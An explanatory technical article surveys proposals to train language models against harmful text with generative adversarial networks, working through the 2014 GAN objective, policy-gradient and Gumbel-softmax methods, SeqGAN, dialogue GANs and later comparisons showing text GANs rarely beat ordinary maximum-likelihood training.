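# Generative adversarial networks for suppressing harmful text

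## The proposal and the adversarial game behind it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator receives those samples mixed with real examples and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* in June 2014. The method became best known for producing realistic images.

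The proposal is to use such a pair on text so that the generator learns not to write harmful content. The generator is a language model, and the real examples are a collection of acceptable writing, called the reference corpus. If training succeeds, the generator writes like the corpus. The corpus contains no threats or recipes for poison, so the generator's output should contain none either. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to define harm, only collect text without it. A looser version replaces the discriminator with a model that scores harm directly, and much of the experimental evidence concerns that version.

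*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often small open models write toxic text. It put the probability of toxic output from Google's Gemma 7B at 98% after toxic prompts and 21% after non-toxic ones. For Bloom 7B, the figures were 96% and 10%. Models explicitly fine-tuned against such output did better. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also starts from the observation that harmless inputs can lead to toxic text.

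### How a language model writes and learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, and *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) describes the finished text as simply these draws in order. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

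$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Ordinary training is maximum-likelihood training, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes as choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. For text, this means raising the probability of each next token in the corpus. Because probabilities must add up to one, making some texts more likely makes others less likely. A model trained only on clean text will therefore tend to make abusive text less likely, even though it never sees an example labelled "abusive".

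The simplest alternative to an adversarial scheme is to keep training the model in the ordinary way on clean text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tried this on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with about 150,000 documents. When the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, the probability that at least one was toxic was 0.59 for toxic prompts and 0.23 for non-toxic ones. Further training on toxic documents instead gave 0.96 and 0.77. The choice of corpus therefore matters a great deal, but GPT-2 still produced toxic text after further training on a clean one.

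### What "harmful text" covers

Toxicity is rude, abusive, threatening or hateful language. Text can be biased without being toxic, for example by repeating a stereotype about a group in polite words. Dangerous advice, such as a wrong drug dose or encouragement to self-harm, may also come in a calm and helpful tone. A method that removes one of these harms may not remove the others.

Most experiments deal with toxicity, largely because labelled examples exist. A harm classifier is a model that learns from such examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. *GeDi* (2020) used comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, where the "toxic" label covers profanity, obscenity, threats, insults or identity hate. *DisCup* (2022) used another Jigsaw collection, with around 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. Labels like these don't indicate whether medical advice is sound. They also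 depend on who assigns them, because people from different regions and political backgrounds disagree about what is offensive.

### The 2014 game

Write $D(x)$ for the discriminator's output on a text $x$: a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that $x$ came from the reference corpus. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution of texts in the corpus and $p_G$ the distribution of texts the generator writes. The game is

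$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives high scores to corpus text, and the second is large when the discriminator gives low scores to the generator's text. Training the discriminator raises the sum and training the generator lowers it, so the game is zero-sum, with one side's gain exactly equal to the other's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

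In co-training, the two models take turns, each updating against the other's latest version. A training round draws a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones and moves the discriminator's parameters a small step uphill on the formula. It then draws new generated samples and moves the generator's parameters a small step downhill. Training the discriminator to perfection in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so the 2014 experiments used one discriminator step for each generator step. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which makes the second term almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from. The experiments therefore trained the generator to raise $\log D(x)$ on generated samples instead of lowering $\log(1 - D(x))$, which leads to the same end point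 but provides a stronger signal at the start.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. A single text $x$ contributes $p_{\text{ref}}(x) \log D(x) + p_G(x) \log(1 - D(x))$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

With the best discriminator substituted in, the game's objective becomes $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the corpus and the generator's output. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by matching the corpus exactly. At that point the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and neither network can improve.

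The convergence proof assumes that both models have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its best form at every step, and that each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a network with limited capacity, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that in practice "the proofs do not apply". They also warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator may produce only a few kinds of output, a problem now called mode collapse. Text poses a further obstacle, which the 2014 paper noted in passing, because the discriminator's signal has to flow back through the sample and separate words block it.

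### Four sentences

Suppose a generator can write only three harmless sentences, A, B and C, and one harmful sentence, H. The reference corpus contains A, B and C in the same relative proportions as the generator's output, but never H.

| Sentence | Reference corpus | Generator at the start | Best discriminator at the start | Generator at the end | Best discriminator at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
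| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| H | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For A the first score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.556. B and C get the same score, because the corpus contains each harmless sentence 1.25 times as often as the generator writes it. H gets 0 / (0 + 0.2) = 0. The generator can therefore do better by writing H less often and the other sentences more often, which is the proposal's aim. With natural logarithms, the value of the game falls from about −1.24 to −1.39, which is −log 4.

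However, H scores zero because it is missing from the corpus, not because of its meaning. A harmless fifth sentence missing from the corpus would score zero too. The discriminator also penalises sentences that are in the corpus if the generator overuses them. If the generator drops H and writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, all its output is harmless, but A scores only 0.385. This discriminator therefore penalises any departure from the corpus, harmful or not. A real corpus lacks almost every sentence anyone might write, so the penalised departures could include an unusual dialect, a rare subject or a clumsy turn of phrase.

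The same kind of adversarial training can teach a model to write abuse if toxic examples replace the harmless corpus. *ToxiGAN* (2026) uses adversarial training to produce toxic sentences as extra training data. It has a separate generator for each class of toxic language, and its discriminator sorts text into the toxic classes, a neutral class and a "fake" class for unrealistic output.

The last column of the table shows that the better the game goes, the less useful its discriminator is afterwards as a filter for harmful text. At the end of the game, the discriminator gives 0.5 to everything the generator writes. For H, the formula gives 0/0, and the 2014 proof explicitly allows the discriminator to be undefined where neither the corpus nor the generator has any text. A real network would still output some number for H, perhaps a low one left over from earlier rounds, but nothing in the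 final stage of training keeps it there.

### The same target by a shorter road

Maximum-likelihood training on this corpus would also arrive at 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, by counting. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) generalize this in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*. They take any function $f$ that flags the generator's text more strongly than the corpus, and call the difference its advantage $a$. Multiplying each text's probability by $e^{-a f(x)}$ and rescaling then produces a model that gives the corpus a higher likelihood. In the four-sentence example, a function that flags only H has an advantage of 0.2. One step lowers the probability of H from 0.20 to 0.17 and raises that of A from 0.40 to 0.415, and repeating it drives H towards zero. Rescaling over every possible text is infeasible for a real language model, so their practical algorithm makes the comparison one token at a time.

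The two criteria can conflict when the model is too crude. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling human ages as equally likely from zero up to some maximum. Maximum likelihood has to set that maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower figure would give that person's age zero probability. The resulting model puts about 17% of humanity at age 100 or over, so it is easy to tell from the real population. They attribute the conflict to the model's weakness and show that it disappears for a broad family of models that includes networks with the usual final layer of a language model. If a GAN converged within that family, it would converge to the maximum-likelihood answer. This result describes where training ends up and leaves open how well either method does with limited data and computing time. Still, it suggests that a discriminator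 with a harmless corpus has to offer a better way of reaching the same goal as maximum likelihood.

### Three designs

Researchers have tried several arrangements under the name of adversarial training, and they differ in what the scoring model learns to do.

1. In design 1, a discriminator trains against a harmless reference corpus. It learns to tell the generator's text from the corpus, and the two models co-train.
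2. In design 2, a fixed harm classifier supplies the reward, the number that training tries to raise. The classifier learns from labelled examples beforehand and stays as it is while the generator trains on its scores.
3. In design 3, the harm classifier keeps learning. People or an automatic rule label the generator's new output as harmful or harmless, and the classifier retrains on those labels while the generator trains on the classifier's scores.

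Only design 1 is a generative adversarial network in the strict sense. One model is trained to raise a quantity and the other to lower it, and the game ends when the generator's text matches the corpus. In design 2 only one model is updated, so the problem is ordinary optimisation. Design 3 looks more like a GAN because both models update in turn, but their objectives do not conflict in the same way, since a generator that writes only A, B and C earns full reward even when the classifier labels every sentence correctly. Because its labels refer to harm, the classifier in design 3 can still recognise H at the end of training, provided that its training data keep some examples of H.

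Scoring harm directly removes the penalty on harmless but unusual text, but it also removes the pressure to write naturally. If the classifier gives A, B and C the same perfect score, a generator that only writes A scores as well as one that writes all three. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows the effect in a small experiment with design 2, where nothing in the training preserved fluency and typical outputs near the end included "contributor contributor". The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Design 3 addresses a different weakness. A fixed classifier will miss some veiled insults, and training can then push the generator towards them. Fresh labels can correct the classifier's mistake.

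Published work does not always fit one design. Arbital, a website that carried early writing on AI alignment, described something close to design 1 without mentioning harm. In its *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an imitator answers questions and scores points when a distinguisher mistakes its answer for a human's. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) is less closely related. Its discriminator compares a language model's internal representations with those of a reference model, so it uses no harmless corpus.

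Brown, Wingate and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces*, combined parts of all three designs. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a small second network to alter its hidden activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This avoided sending a training signal back through words. A discriminator trained alongside the small network learned to tell altered activations from GPT-2's normal ones, which kept the alterations plausible. A content classifier, trained beforehand, scored whether the activations would lead to unwanted language. In some experiments the researchers also kept retraining that classifier on labels from the newly generated text, so that the small network could not exploit its weaknesses.

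On prompts that tended to draw offensive language from GPT-2, the adversarial system cut the share of outputs containing at least one of 116 listed terms from 88.4% to 58.0%. For a short list of racial slurs, the share fell from 52.1% to 0.5% on 140 prompts. In a separate comparison on 500 prompts, the system cut offensive output from 28.4% to 17.6%, while a simple baseline that suppressed the target words during sampling cut it to 16.6%. Human raters also found the baseline's text more fluent, scoring it 3.45 out of 5 against 2.94. Counting listed words favours a method that blocks those words, and such a method cannot catch an insult phrased in ordinary vocabulary. But the study's labels also came from word lists, so it gives no evidence that the adversarial system could catch one either.

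## Passing a discriminator's score back through words, 2014 to 2017

When a GAN produces images, the generator learns from the discriminator's score by backpropagation. This procedure calculates the slope of the score with respect to every pixel, which might show, for example, that brightening one pixel slightly would raise the score. Because the generator computes its pixels from its parameters by smooth operations, the chain rule converts the slopes for pixels into slopes for parameters. Training then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the score.

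With text, the chain breaks where a program draws a token. Suppose a generator has written "I will", gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "now" a probability of 0.4, and will finish with "hurt you". The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "not" if the number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.3, raising the probability of "not" to 0.61 leaves the sentence and its score the same. If the number is 0.605, the same change turns a threat into a reassurance and the score jumps. The slope of the score with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) note in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* that the gradients reaching the generator are always zero. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) add in *SeqGAN* that a "slight change" to a token makes little sense anyway, since the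 vocabulary probably has no word at the new position.

In 2016 and 2017 researchers tried three ways to pass the discriminator's score back through words. They treated the score as a reward, replaced the choice of a single token with a smooth blend of tokens, or moved the adversarial training into a continuous space underlying the words. The text GANs they built followed design 1, but the reference corpora were texts such as poems, speeches and subtitles, not selected for harmlessness, and none of the experiments measured harm.

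### Learning from the score alone

The score of a single sentence jumps, but the average score over everything the generator might write does not. If the generator writes text $x$ with probability $p_G(x)$ and the text earns reward $r(x)$, the average reward changes smoothly with the probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_G(x)\, r(x) = \sum_x r(x)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_G(x) \,\big]$$

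The last step works because the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. The result is an average over the generator's output, which a program can estimate by sampling. The generator writes a batch of texts, the discriminator scores them, and training raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its reward. This is the policy gradient, and its basic form is called REINFORCE. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here each action is the next token. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes such methods as the usual way to train a GAN on discrete data.

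The formula uses only the reward's value, not its slope, so a harm classifier or a human rater can replace the discriminator. This is why designs 2 and 3 can use the same method.

In the four-sentence example, 80% of the generator's initial output has a reward of 0.556 and the rest has a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 0.444. Suppose the generator stores one number, a logit, for each sentence. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the mean reward with respect to a sentence's logit is then $p(x)\,(r(x) - 0.444)$. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, followed by retraining the discriminator to its new optimum.

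| Sentence | Probability before | Reward | Gradient | Probability after | New discriminator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.556 | +0.044 | 0.413 | 0.548 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.556 | +0.033 | 0.306 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.556 | +0.011 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| H | 0.200 | 0 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0 |

The harmful sentence, H, becomes less likely, as intended. C earned the same reward as A but gains no probability, because the gradient for each sentence is proportional to how often the generator already writes it. The retrained discriminator now gives C the highest score, so later updates will favour it. If the rewards stayed fixed, A's probability would keep rising relative to C's until H had disappeared.

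Goodfellow worked out which reward would make this update match maximum-likelihood training. It is the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_G(x)$, which equals $D(x)/(1-D(x))$ for the best discriminator. In the example, the rewards become 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 0, with a mean of 1, and the gradients become +0.1, +0.075, +0.025 and −0.2. Each gradient equals the corpus probability minus the generator's. Maximum likelihood gets the same gradient directly from the corpus, without a discriminator or samples from the generator.

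### The noise in the estimate

The table averages over every sentence the generator could write, which is impossible for a real language model. Suppose training instead draws one sentence per update. If it draws A, the plain formula raises A's logit by 0.333 and lowers B's by 0.167, so B becomes less likely only because A was drawn. If it draws H, the reward is zero and there is no update. H still becomes less likely on average, but only because the other sentences become more likely when they are drawn.

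The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the mean reward, from each reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 0.444, a draw of H lowers its logit by 0.356, and the total variance of the four gradient estimates falls from 0.149 to 0.031. Much noise remains in realistic problems. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of the plain estimator grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample, which makes it slow to converge.

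### SeqGAN

A discriminator scores a finished text, but the generator chooses each token separately. If a twenty-word sentence scores 0.1, the score alone doesn't show which word lowered it. SeqGAN addressed this credit-assignment problem by completing each unfinished sentence several times and averaging the scores.

Suppose the generator has written "You are", and four random completions score 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.45. It then writes "worthless", and four completions of "You are worthless" score 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.05. The drop suggests that "worthless" did the damage. These averages, called Monte Carlo estimates, take the place of the single reward in the policy gradient. For a text of $n$ tokens,

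$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim p_G(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}\big[\, Q(x_1, \dots, x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_G(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward. $Q$ is the mean discriminator score over $N$ completions of the first $i$ tokens, or simply the discriminator's score once the text is complete. Yu and colleagues used the generator itself to write the completions. The full procedure has four steps:

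1. Train the generator on the corpus by maximum likelihood.
2. Generate text, and train the discriminator to tell it from the corpus.
3. Write new text, estimate $Q$ for every token, and update the generator by policy gradient.
4. Generate fresh text, retrain the discriminator on equal amounts of real and generated text, and return to step 3.

The generator was a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The discriminator was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short windows of neighbouring tokens.

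For the main experiment, the researchers used a recurrent network with random parameters, which they called the oracle, to generate a training corpus of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. Because the oracle assigns an exact probability to any sequence, they could measure how plausible each generator's output was. They averaged the oracle's negative log-probability over 100,000 generated sequences, where lower is better.

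| Method | Score under the oracle |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU as reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

Scheduled sampling is ordinary training, except that the model's own tokens gradually replace some of the corpus tokens it continues from. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. SeqGAN's lead over the BLEU version is informative because both use policy gradients, but only SeqGAN has a scorer that keeps learning. Still, maximum-likelihood training alone had already achieved about four-fifths of SeqGAN's improvement over random tokens.

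The measure also has a serious flaw because it checks whether the generated text is plausible, but not whether the generator can write everything in the corpus. In the four-sentence example, a perfect copy of the corpus scores 0.974, while a generator that writes only A scores 0.693, which counts as better. SeqGAN's advantage could therefore come partly from a loss of variety. Comparisons from 2018 onwards, which also measured variety, found that ordinary training did better.

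To test SeqGAN on real text, Yu and colleagues trained models on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts to judge 60 poems, a third of them real. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, against 42% for maximum likelihood and 60% for the real poems. Each poem had only twenty characters, which leaves little room for incoherence. The gains were smaller on 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, where BLEU rose from 0.519 to 0.556 for three-word sequences and from 0.416 to 0.427 for four-word sequences.

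Training was sensitive to its schedule. With many generator updates for each round of discriminator training, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Cutting the maximum-likelihood stage to 20 passes over the data made the adversarial stage slow and unstable. The discriminator could then confidently reject almost everything, so nearly every token received the same low reward. Because the policy gradient depends on differences between rewards, the generator had little to learn from.

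### Dialogue and partial replies

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to conversation. The generator replied to the preceding lines of a dialogue, and the discriminator estimated whether a person had written the reply. Like SeqGAN, this was design 1. The reference corpus was OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

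Li and colleagues illustrate credit assignment with the question "what's your name", to which a person answers "I am John" and the model answers "I don't know". Plain REINFORCE penalises all three words of the model's reply equally, although "I" was a good start. Li and colleagues tried two ways to reward each step separately. One was SeqGAN's method, with five completions per partial reply. The other trained the discriminator to score partial replies directly, using prefixes cut from human and generated replies. Training on heavily overlapping prefixes of the same reply led to overfitting, so they used only one random prefix from each reply.

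Scoring partial replies directly was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate, and scoring completed replies worked better when time allowed. A 20-token reply needed 100 completions, and a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor, so the researchers spread the work over eight.

Another option is to train a network, called a critic, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished text. In *ACtuAL*, Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) trained a critic with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one made a step later. The generator then learned from the critic instead of from gradients through the discriminator. They reported improvements over standard training on language-modelling tasks.

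Li and colleagues found that training with the adversarial reward alone collapsed within hours, even with a baseline and a pre-trained generator. They attribute the collapse to the discriminator rejecting every reply after the generator produces a few bad batches. The generator then receives only low rewards, with no example of a good reply, and is very unlikely to find one by chance. They fixed this by also training the generator on the human replies, as if each had earned a reward of 1. They acknowledge that this amounts to alternating between adversarial and maximum-likelihood training. This makes it hard to tell how much of the final system's quality came from the discriminator.

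To test the result, they trained a separate evaluator to tell human from machine replies. An evaluator that could not tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The trained evaluator was wrong on 9.8% of the adversarial model's replies with step-by-step rewards and on 8.0% with plain REINFORCE. For the ordinarily trained model, the error rate was 4.9% when the model always picked the most probable word and 37.2% when it drew its words at random. Those randomly drawn replies were sometimes incoherent or off topic, so a model can evidently raise a learned evaluator's error rate without writing well.

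Human evaluation supported the adversarial model more clearly. Three judges compared its replies to 200 messages with those of a conventionally trained system that reranked its candidate replies by how well they fitted the preceding message. The judges preferred the adversarial model in 62% of cases and the other system in 18%. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Preliminary machine translation tests showed no clear benefit.

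The choice of corpus matters for the proposal to suppress harmful text, because subtitles contain many threats and insults, and training on them does not teach a discriminator to penalise either. When asked "what are you going to do?", the model trained with plain REINFORCE replied "i'm going to get you".

### Why rare harm is hard to train away

The harmful sentence H made up 20% of the generator's output at the start. A more realistic rate for a model that already behaves fairly well might be one harmful text in 1,000. At that rate, the probability that a batch of 1,000 samples contains no harmful text is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Those batches give the policy gradient no harmful text to penalise and the discriminator no new example to learn from. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one harmful text and the remaining 26% contain two or more, so the estimated penalty varies from zero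 to several times its true size. If harm occurs once in 100,000 texts, 99% of batches of 1,000 contain none.

Larger batches reduce this noise, but the average gradient is also small. The gradient on H's logit is $p(H)\,(r(H) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward, so it shrinks as H becomes less likely, and training slows down. The gradient was −0.089 when $p(H)$ was 0.2, and it is about −0.0005 when $p(H)$ is 0.001. With exact gradients, a step size of 1 and the best discriminator at every step, halving $p(H)$ takes about nine updates from 0.2 and about 1,400 from 0.001.

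Unlike this example, a real network shares parameters between texts, so penalising one insult can make similar insults less likely even if they never appear in a batch. This helps less with harmful text unlike anything in the batch.

Sampling enough harmful replies also takes a long time. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, collecting about 100 harmful replies means generating about 100,000. At the speed Li and colleagues reported for a single processor, scoring those with completions would have taken about 13 hours. If one reply in a million were harmful, it would have taken about a year and a half. Hardware is far faster now, but the number of samples needed is the same.

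### Blending tokens

A smooth approximation to sampling avoids these noisy rewards by letting backpropagation work again. It starts from a way to draw tokens exactly: add independent random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each token, and pick the token with the highest total. All the randomness is now in the noise, and the only obstacle left is the abrupt step of picking the highest. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax. For token probabilities $\pi_i$ and noise $g_i$, the output is a list of weights

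$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the blend favors the highest-scoring word. If "not" scores 1 higher than "now" after the noise is added, a temperature of 5 gives a blend of 55% "not" and 45% "now". A temperature of 1 gives 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives more than 99.99% "not".

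The gradient is correct for blends of tokens but biased for the whole tokens that the finished generator has to write. For example, the discriminator's score for "I will" followed by a mixture of "not" and "now" may be a poor guide to its score for either real sentence. Lowering the temperature brings the blends closer to whole tokens but makes the gradients more variable, so Jang and colleagues recommend starting high and cooling gradually to a value above zero. They also describe a "straight-through" version that passes on a whole token and uses the blend only to calculate the gradient. The discriminator then scores real text, but the gradient is still an approximation.

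In their experiments, Gumbel-softmax beat the policy gradient by a wide margin. In completing images of handwritten digits, its error was 59.0, compared with 73.1 for the policy gradient. That task used 20 variables with ten options each, whereas a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step.

Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tried the method in a GAN on a very small language of arithmetic expressions, such as "x+x-x/x", with at most 12 characters each. They trained on 5,000 examples and lowered the temperature from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. The generator learned to alternate letters and operators to some extent, and some samples came very close to the training data, but many others broke the grammar by putting several operators in a row. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato presented the work as a proof of concept.

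A simpler variant skips the noise and gives the discriminator the generator's probabilities directly. Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, and Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, developed this in parallel. However, real text consists of whole tokens, each with a weight of 1 on one word and 0 on all others, so a discriminator can succeed by checking for whole tokens without learning anything about language. *TextKD-GAN* (2019) illustrates this with a two-word vocabulary, in which the real words are two points and the generator's outputs lie on the line between them, making them very easy to tell apart. To address this, it passes the real text through a model that turns it into blends of words too.

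Kusner and Hernández-Lobato had softened their real examples too, putting a weight of about 0.9 on the correct character. Gulrajani and colleagues instead replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the original GAN objective with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because blends and whole tokens don't overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum and provides no useful gradient for the generator. Under the Wasserstein distance, a blend with 99% on "not" is closer to real text than one with 60%. This method requires a discriminator whose score changes no faster than its input, which they encouraged by penalising slopes of the score that differ from 1.

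The method produced passages of 32 characters, such as "Busino game camperate spent odea". Gulrajani and colleagues attributed the frequent spelling errors to their generator choosing each character independently, and said it was unclear whether the approach would scale beyond a toy model. Rajeswar and colleagues worked with whole words as well as characters, using a vocabulary of up to 30,000 words. Their recurrent generators had to start with five-word sentences and gradually lengthen them. The researchers acknowledged that text GANs still lagged "far behind likelihood based methods".

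### Working behind the words

In the remaining approach, the generator and discriminator work with lists of numbers instead of words. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, its code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the code. The generator turned random noise into codes, and the discriminator compared these with the codes of real sentences. Because codes are continuous, the discriminator's score could be backpropagated to the generator, as it is for images. The encoder also trained against the discriminator, which made the codes of real sentences easier for the generator to imitate. All the networks were updated in turn throughout training. To write a sentence, the generator produced a code and the decoder turned it into words.

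The researchers tested the system on short sentences by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. A model trained on real text gave their samples a perplexity of 44.3, against 18.8 for samples from an ordinary language model, so the adversarial samples were less fluent. The researchers also trained new models on 100,000 samples from each system and tested them on real text. The model trained on adversarial samples scored 82.2, against 90.6 for the one trained on the ordinary model's samples, which suggests that the adversarial samples covered more of the language. A model trained on real text scored 27.4. The variety depended on the learned generator, since a version that drew its codes from a fixed distribution repeated the same samples and scored 980.

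An extension of this work comes closer to the proposal for suppressing harmful text. A classifier learned to detect whether a code came from a positive or a negative restaurant review, while the encoder learned to remove that information. Separate decoders for positive and negative text then added the chosen sentiment. Human judges found that the sentiment changed as intended in 74% of cases, compared with 57% for an earlier method. In principle, the same approach could rewrite abusive text as polite text. But a stronger adversarial penalty, which raised the success rate on an automatic test from 73.4% to 81.8%, also reduced the overlap with the original sentence, measured by BLEU, from 31 to 20.

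The discriminator receives only codes, which limits its use for suppressing harm because it can accept a code that the decoder then turns into something offensive. When Zhao and colleagues used the system to change the topic of online questions from science to politics, a question about black holes came out as "what is an event with black people?" They also acknowledge that matching the codes may not match the texts. They prove that a version of their objective limits how far the two distributions of text can differ, but the proof requires the generated codes to match the real ones exactly, which practical training only approximates.

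## Text GANs compared with ordinary training, 2018 to 2021

Maximum-likelihood training aims at the same distribution as a GAN and is much simpler. Researchers who expected a GAN to get closer to that distribution usually cited exposure bias. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each token of a human text from the human tokens before it, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes. Ranzato et al. (2015) argued in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that errors would quickly accumulate. One odd word creates a context unlike anything in the corpus, which makes the next word more likely to be odd too. If errors do accumulate this way, a model trained only on harmless text might still drift into harmful text through its own mistakes.

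*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that exposure bias comes from the training procedure, not the structure of the model. A different procedure might therefore remove it. Scheduled sampling is only a partial remedy, because the target is still the corpus token. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the corpus sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", so training pushes it to write "walk" again. A GAN avoids this problem because the generator writes whole texts during training and the discriminator scores them as they are.

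Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tested whether this advantage appeared in practice. All the GANs they compared followed design 1. The reference corpora were mostly news, image captions and encyclopedia articles, and none of the studies measured harm.

### Scores that ignored variety

Early text GANs seemed to beat ordinary training, but most of the tests measured only the quality of individual sentences. SeqGAN's oracle score had this flaw, and so does BLEU, since a generator that repeats one good sentence can get a perfect score. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) points out that human raters also miss such repetition, because they usually see one sample at a time. *The Suitability of Generative Adversarial Training for BERT Natural Language Generation* (Longwill, 2020) recounts that raters preferred text from MaskGAN, a 2018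 system that fills in blanks, to text from an ordinarily trained model, but counts of distinct word sequences showed mode collapse in MaskGAN.

BLEU is also a weak test of quality. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simple model that chooses each word based only on the previous four. The model scored 20.67, almost the same as real news text at 20.73, even though it wrote phrases such as "60 years on the fact that at moment".

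Semeniuta and colleagues also objected that published comparisons reported only each GAN's best run. They searched 100 settings for each model, then retrained the model with its best setting seven times from different random starting points. No GAN did convincingly better than an ordinary language model, and adversarial training consistently made results worse in the searches.

Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, found a similar result with a different test. They gave each model real Wikipedia text and measured how well it predicted the next character, in bits per character (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 1.85 after its ordinary pre-training and 1.99 after adversarial training. The best ordinary language model scored 1.19, and random guessing would score 4.75. Because this test supplies human-written context at every step, it cannot show any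 benefit from removing exposure bias.

### The temperature sweep

*Language GANs Falling Short*, by Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), made the most thorough comparison. It varied the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. An ordinary model trained on news wrote ungrammatical sentences at a temperature of 2, grammatical but often incoherent ones at 1, and good, still varied ones at 0.7. At 0, it wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

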